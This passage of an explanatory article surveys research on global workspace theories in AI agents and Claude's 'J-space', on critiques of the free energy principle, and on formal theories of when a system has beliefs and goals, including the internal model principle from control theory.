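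The weakest step is the attention schema. AI researchers already had generative models and attention mechanisms that could plausibly serve as the first two parts. For the third, Juliani and colleagues admitted that self-awareness "is not clearly mechanistically defined". They suggested several substitutes, including programs that learn how to learn and a controller that allocates computing effort. It is unclear that any of these amounts to a model of oneself, though they may well be useful.

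The argument also relies heavily on definitions. Tulving's mental time travel includes awareness of oneself as the traveller, so it requires self-awareness by definition. It doesn't follow that a system needs self-awareness to learn quickly, or even to imagine unfamiliar situations. Juliani and colleagues concluded that access consciousness and general intelligence go together, with some caveats, but they make a better case that the abilities in the table are useful than that intelligence requires all of them. They didn't build or test anything, so the proposal was mainly a research plan.

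### An agent with a workspace

Araya researchers later built one part of this plan. In *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2024) trained an agent they designed to have all four workspace properties from the 2023 report. Juliani, by then at Microsoft Research, helped with the method.

The agent moved through simulated buildings made from 3D scans of real ones and had to find an object by its sound. There were 21 kinds of object, such as a dripping sink or a crackling fireplace. The sound stopped partway through, so the agent had to use what it had heard and what it could see. It could go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. Dossa and colleagues trained it to imitate 500,000 recorded steps from a program that already had the route.

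Separate modules processed sight and sound, and an attention mechanism selected what entered the workspace. The workspace then sent its contents back to both modules at the next step, a broadcast that the Perceiver lacked. The comparison agent had the same two modules and a standard recurrent memory, but no broadcast or attention mechanism. The team trained both designs with five memory sizes, from 32 to 512 units, and repeated each run five times.

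The workspace agent reached the object in about 80% of trials at every size except 256, where some runs went badly. The comparison agent exceeded 60% at every size but was less reliable, and it matched the workspace agent only when its memory was large. An agent choosing random actions never succeeded. An earlier agent, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 25% of trials, but it had no expert to copy, so its score is weak evidence about the value of a workspace.

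The advantage at small sizes fits the theory, since a workspace should matter most when capacity is scarce. Agents with small workspaces also mixed sight and sound and shifted their attention during a trial, while those with the largest ones settled on a fixed pattern almost immediately. The comparison agent lacked both broadcast and attention, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The broadcast may have, because in the agents' weights both sensory modules favored it over the current input.

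One result went against the theory. Dossa and colleagues trained small networks to identify the target object from the contents of each agent's memory. For both designs, this worked while the sound was playing, but accuracy fell abruptly once it stopped. A workspace is supposed to keep important information available, but here it apparently lost the target's identity. The agents often succeeded anyway, perhaps because they were already close enough to find the object by sight.

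Dossa and colleagues suspected that the task was too easy to reveal the benefits of a workspace. They also considered that the benefits might be trivial, or that the 2023 properties might be too vague to capture what makes the brain's workspace useful. They thought vagueness was the more likely of these two, because evolution has preserved workspace-like activity in the brain even though it uses a lot of energy.

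### A workspace that nobody designed

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Claude is a Transformer, the design the 2023 report considered a weak candidate.

They looked for concepts that the model was ready to put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in internal activity would affect the words the model produced then or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. The averaging picks out activity that generally prepares the model to use a word, whether or not the model uses it on a given occasion. They called the resulting set of representations the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity.

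They had selected these representations only because the model could report them, but they found that it also reasoned with them. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space but not in the sentence. In another test, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and the country's old currency as the franc, but still continued the passage in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model remained fluent but struggled with more complex reasoning.

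Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have found the brain's architecture in the model. The model has no clearly separate input modules, and it broadcasts information in a single pass through its layers, without loops. They took no position on whether the model has experiences.

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits them and Jean-Pierre Changeux with the brain-based version of the theory that inspired much of the work, so they had a stake in the result. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) called the work a landmark because it gives the theory a concrete mechanism that researchers can test. They were most interested that the structure had emerged through training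 without anyone designing it.

They also listed important differences. Activity in a brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, whereas Claude only processes information in response to input. They allowed that Claude's successive layers, and the words it feeds back to itself, may partly make up for the lack of loops. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations. Information enters the brain's workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing event called ignition. Later analyses found something similar when Claude resolved ambiguous evidence, but Dehaene and Naccache still considered the limits on its capacity uncertain.

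Unlike Juliani, they don't treat experience as a separate question. They think being conscious of information is just having it enter the workspace, and that the puzzle about experience will disappear once scientists understand the processing well enough. Someone who rejects that view can accept the results of every experiment on Claude and still doubt that Claude feels anything.

The finding changes where to look for a workspace. Juliani's Perceiver paper and the 2023 report both relied heavily on a network's design, such as which parts connect to which. Claude's design contains no separate workspace, but training produced something that performs many of the same functions. Juliani's broader claim about Transformers therefore looks stronger than it did in 2023. Gurnee and colleagues did not test the Perceiver, however, and it still lacks broadcast back to its input modules.

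Interfering with the J-space harms flexible reasoning much more than routine writing, which also gives some experimental support to the workspace part of the system proposed in the 2022 argument about intelligence. Full mental time travel would also require a lasting memory of one's own past, which Claude lacks.

There is some early evidence on self-awareness, the weakest part of the proposal. When Claude was told to suppress a thought and failed, the word "damn" appeared in the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache likened this to the error monitoring that accompanies self-awareness in people. Such monitoring seems to appear only after the training that turns a basic language model into an assistant, so researchers can compare a model before and after it develops.

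## Martin Biehl and Manuel Baltieri on what makes a system an agent

People say that a thermostat "wants" a room to be 20 degrees and "thinks" it is too cold. Biehl and Baltieri have both studied when such descriptions of a physical system are justified. Each first criticised a popular answer, the free energy principle. Biehl then helped develop an alternative, and in 2025 the two used it to connect control theory with theories of belief.

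### The free energy principle and its critics

The neuroscientist Karl Friston, of University College London, proposed that anything that persists can be described as inferring the causes of what it senses. He divides the world into four groups of variables. For a bacterium, these could be the chemicals around it (external), the receptors on its surface (sensory), the parts that move it (active) and its inner chemistry (internal). The sensory and active variables form a Markov blanket, which means that once their values are known, the external variables give no further information about the internal ones.

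Friston also assumes a steady state, in which some conditions of the whole system stay more probable than others. "Surprise" measures how improbable the current condition is. Free energy is surprise plus the gap between the belief that a theorist assigns to the internal variables and the correct probabilities for the outside world. If the gap is zero, the internal variables look as if they have done Bayesian inference, updating probabilities on new evidence.

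Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, divided Friston's 2013 version of the argument into six steps:

1. Describe the whole system's motion in terms of how probable its states are.
2. Describe the motion of the internal and active variables in the same way, using only how the probability changes with those variables themselves.
3. Assert that some assignment of beliefs to internal states allows free energy to replace surprise in this description (the "free energy lemma").
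4. Conclude that the gap stays the same when the internal and active variables change.
5. Conclude that the gap is zero.
6. Interpret the result as Bayesian inference.

Biehl and colleagues found that steps 2, 3 and 5 don't follow, and gave counterexamples. Step 5 fails because a gap that never changes can still be large, just as a clock can always be three hours slow. They constructed a system in which the gap could be arbitrarily large. They also found that Friston's papers defined a Markov blanket in two ways, neither of which implies the other. One definition is about which variables influence which, and the other is about statistical independence.

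They left open whether someone could repair the argument. Their objections don't apply to programs built to minimise free energy, because the designer assumes from the start what Friston was trying to prove.

Friston and two colleagues replied a month later in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020), writing that of the critics' points "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They conceded that early versions had not made explicit that the principle applies only when the blanket arises from sparse connections, with no variable influenced by all the others. In the published version (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021), they also acknowledged that the 2013 paper had failed to specify which internal states carry the beliefs. They now assigned beliefs to the average internal state for a given condition of the blanket, not to the internal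 state at each moment.

They considered the size of the gap unimportant as long as it was roughly constant, but admitted that nothing guarantees this. They offered two ways to keep the Bayesian reading. A theorist can stipulate that the beliefs are correct, which makes the gap zero but doesn't specify how internal states encode those beliefs. Alternatively, the theorist can choose a form for the beliefs, such as a bell curve, and accept that the system only roughly performs approximate inference.

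Biehl and colleagues regarded the version with averages as a different theory, to which their technical critique does not apply. Their new worry was that the average internal state depends entirely on the blanket, so it can't carry any information about the outside world that the blanket lacks. This makes it unclear why anyone should locate the beliefs inside the system rather than in its boundary.

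The critics were right about the 2013 argument, and the reply mostly defends a revised one. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis on the principle's foundations by a researcher who had studied with Friston, includes a similar recollection that the principle seemed to be a physicist's intuition that still lacked a rigorous basis.

### Are Markov blankets real boundaries?

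Baltieri's criticism was philosophical. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga et al., 2022), he and three co-authors argued that the term "Markov blanket" had changed its meaning. He worked at RIKEN at the time, according to the preprint, so the paper is not Araya work. Baltieri (2021) credits the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg with leading it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for statistical models. Suppose someone wants to know whether a lawn is wet. If they know whether it rained, whether the sprinkler ran and whether the grass is slippery, knowing the season adds nothing. These three facts form a blanket around the wetness of the lawn, but they don't physically enclose it. Friston and others use blankets to mark where an agent ends and its environment begins. Bruineberg and colleagues called the original kind "Pearl blankets"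 and argued that a useful feature of a model is not necessarily a boundary in the world.

The journal published the article with 35 commentaries and a response from the authors. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcomed the distinction but thought it too sharp, because they saw a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) went further, arguing that even if one accepts Friston's kind of blanket, it doesn't achieve what supporters of the principle expect of it.

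### Reading beliefs into a machine

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), Virgo, Biehl (then at Araya) and McGregor proposed a test for whether a system can be described as having beliefs. The test is based on how the system changes rather than on whether it has a boundary and a steady state. They adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that describing something as having beliefs is a stance an observer takes, but they wanted the system's physics to limit which descriptions are allowed.

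They started with a machine, which has a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. To interpret the machine, an observer adds two things:

- **A model** of how some hidden part of the world produces the inputs.
- **An interpretation map**, which assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden part. The observer reads this distribution as the machine's belief.

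The interpretation must be consistent. After an input, the belief assigned to the new state must equal the Bayesian update of the belief assigned to the old one. When the hidden part doesn't change over time, the condition is:

ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) ÷ P(s | y)

Here y is the old state, s is the input and y′ is any state the machine could then enter. ψ(h | y) is the belief in hypothesis h assigned to state y, and φ(s | h) is the probability of the input if h is true. P(s | y) is the overall probability of the input under the old belief. If that probability is zero, Bayes' rule is undefined, so any new belief is acceptable. A more general version covers hidden states that change.

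One of their examples is a machine that counts heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Both counts start at 1, so after 3 heads and 1 tail its state is (4, 2). An observer can read this state as a belief about the coin's probability h of landing heads, given by the distribution Beta(4, 2), whose density is proportional to h³(1 − h). Under this belief, the probability that the next toss lands heads is 2/3.

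If the next toss is heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by h. The result is proportional to h⁴(1 − h), which is Beta(5, 2), and the predicted probability of heads rises to 5/7. The machine has only added 1 to a counter, but this puts it in state (5, 2), to which the observer had already assigned Beta(5, 2). The same holds for every toss, so the reading is consistent.

Another observer might take the machine to be deciding between two coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time, and this reading is also consistent. Under it, only the difference between the counters matters, and each extra head triples the odds in favour of the first coin.

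| Tosses so far | State | Unknown bias: belief | Chance of heads | Two coins: belief in the 75% coin | Chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | (4, 2) | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | (5, 2) | Beta(5, 2) | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 3 heads, 2 tails | (4, 3) | Beta(4, 3) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The two readings give different predictions for the same physical state, and measuring the machine's internal workings cannot settle which is right. Virgo and colleagues suggested that wider facts might settle it, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for.

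The test rules out some readings. Suppose a faulty counter misses one head in a thousand. From (4, 2), a head usually moves the machine to (5, 2) but occasionally leaves it at (4, 2). Consistency requires both states to represent the updated belief, Beta(5, 2). The state (4, 2) still represents Beta(4, 2), so the reading fails. It would fail even if the fault were rarer, because the condition depends only on which changes are possible, not on how likely they are.

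This severely limits machines with finitely many states. If every input can take the machine from any state to any other, the updated belief has to match the belief assigned to every state, so all the beliefs must be identical. Such a machine never learns anything under any consistent interpretation. Real devices and cells are noisy, so very few may pass the exact test. Virgo and colleagues expected that a similar condition could be written for approximate inference but had not yet worked it out.

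Their theory also differs from Friston's in how it assigns beliefs to a system. Friston derives them from the true behaviour of the system's surroundings, which must have reached a steady state. Virgo and colleagues derive them from the machine alone, so the beliefs can be consistent but wrong. If someone feeds the coin counter strictly alternating heads and tails, the first reading still describes it as increasingly confident that its inputs come from a fair coin.

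### Adding goals, and the objection from triviality

In 2022 Biehl, by then at Cross Labs, and Virgo extended the theory to systems that act toward goals. They used partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard model of choosing actions when the true state of the world is hidden. A POMDP specifies the hidden states, how actions change them, what the agent observes and what rewards it receives. A system counts as solving a POMDP if it has a consistent interpretation map for the hidden states and if its action in each of its own states is the best one given the belief the map assigns to that state. For Biehl and Virgo, an agent is a system together with such an interpretation.

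For example, suppose the coin counter also bets on each toss and earns a point for each correct bet. In state (4, 2) the belief favours heads, so the best action is to bet on heads. A machine that always bets on the side with the higher count solves this problem. One that always bets on the lower count instead solves the problem in which each wrong bet earns a point.

This flexibility leads to the main objection. If every action earns the same reward, any behaviour is an optimal solution to the problem. A rock could then qualify as an agent with no preferences and no informative beliefs. Virgo and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that every machine has a trivial interpretation of the belief part.

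In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo used a related framework to prove that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though that interpretation may be trivial. Neither Biehl nor Baltieri was an author. The paper describes a system only by its outward behaviour, and its goal as making some event happen at least once.

They then looked for systems that such a description picks out uniquely, meaning that no other behaviour would be optimal for that goal and environment. These turned out to be exactly the deterministic systems, which always respond in the same way to the same history. A random system can't be singled out in this way, because if it is optimal to choose randomly between two actions, it is equally good always to choose one of them. (Limits on memory can create exceptions.)

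But a unique description doesn't make something an agent in the everyday sense. For any deterministic device, a theorist can invent an environment that rewards it for doing exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues accept this. They study when a system behaves *as if* it were an agent and take no position on whether real agency requires more.

The objection is therefore right that these theories can't be used on their own to distinguish agents from non-agents. They can still be used to show that particular claims about a system's beliefs and goals are inconsistent. To separate a dog from a rock, a theorist would need a further rule for preferring some interpretations, perhaps because they are simpler or fit the real environment better.

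McGregor and colleagues also found that beliefs and goals can't be fully separated. In their framework, a system can always be interpreted as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided that it also assumes it hasn't yet succeeded. The goal is to succeed at least once, so the system's actions matter only if it hasn't yet succeeded, and it should choose them for that case.

### The internal model principle

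Control theory, the engineering study of how to keep systems on target, has its own account of when a device contains a model of the world. In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby summed up the idea as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." The internal model principle is a family of theorems that make this idea precise.

Suppose a heater must keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees while the outside alternates between warm days and cold nights. It turns off when the greenhouse is too hot, turns on when it is too cold, and otherwise switches at each step. Once the heater is in time with the outside, the temperature stays at 20 degrees, so the thermometer gives it no further information. It stays on target only because its switching follows the cycle of day and night, and in this sense it contains a model of the outside.

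Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examined whether the model in that principle is the same kind cognitive scientists mean when they describe the brain as a Bayesian reasoner. The paper lists Baltieri at Araya, which suggests that Baltieri was still there in March 2025. It lists Biehl at Cross Labs, Matteo Capucci at the University of Strathclyde and as an independent researcher, and Nathaniel Virgo at the University of Hertfordshire and the Earth-Life Science Institute. Moonshot funded Baltieri's part of the work.

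They define a model as a map from the states of one system onto the states of a simpler one. The map has to respect change: letting the first system take a step and then mapping the result must give the same answer as mapping first and then letting the simpler system take a step. They traced the classic theorem to four assumptions:

1. The environment affects the controlled system (here, the greenhouse) but nothing affects the environment.
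2. The controller succeeds: from any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target and stays there.
3. Once on target, the controller changes without reacting to the system it controls.
4. Once on target, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

Baltieri and colleagues proved from the first three assumptions that the controller models the whole system, including itself. The fourth, which they found hard to justify, is needed to conclude that it models the environment in particular. The third is also strong, because it excludes any controller that has to keep correcting for random noise and so never stops reacting.

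They derived beliefs from models by running the map backwards. Suppose the greenhouse weather repeats a cycle of dry day, dry night, wet day and wet night, and rain doesn't affect the temperature. The heater needs only two states, on and off. Running the map backwards from "on" gives the set {dry night, wet night}, which an observer can read as the belief that it is night and may or may not be raining. At the next step the heater turns off, and the set becomes {dry day, wet day}. These beliefs list possibilities without giving them probabilities. Baltieri and colleagues proved that, for systems without outside inputs, any model of this kind yields a consistent interpretation in the sense of the 2021 theory.

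This connects two fields that use the word "model" differently, but the beliefs it produces are very simple and don't depend on observations. Learning that last night was dry would not change the heater's next belief, because under this reading a dry night can lead to either kind of day, although in fact a wet day always follows. The beliefs also never overlap, since each state of the world belongs to only one of them. The coin counter's beliefs are richer because they change with each toss and different beliefs cover the same possible biases. Baltieri and colleagues concluded that the Bayesian definition is the more general of the two.

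The result also supports the idea that controllers contain representations less strongly than its name suggests, because the model is a relation that an engineer can find between two systems and not necessarily a separate part inside the controller.

### Relevance to AI alignment

The 2020 critique, the 2021 theory and the 2025 paper make no claims about AI alignment, although Baltieri has spoken about related ideas at alignment meetings. McGregor and colleagues come closest when they say that the old dispute over whether thermostats are agents continues in arguments about large language models. Their results suggest that alignment researchers would have difficulty inferring an AI system's goals from its behaviour, because many combinations of goals and beliefs can fit the same behaviour equally well.
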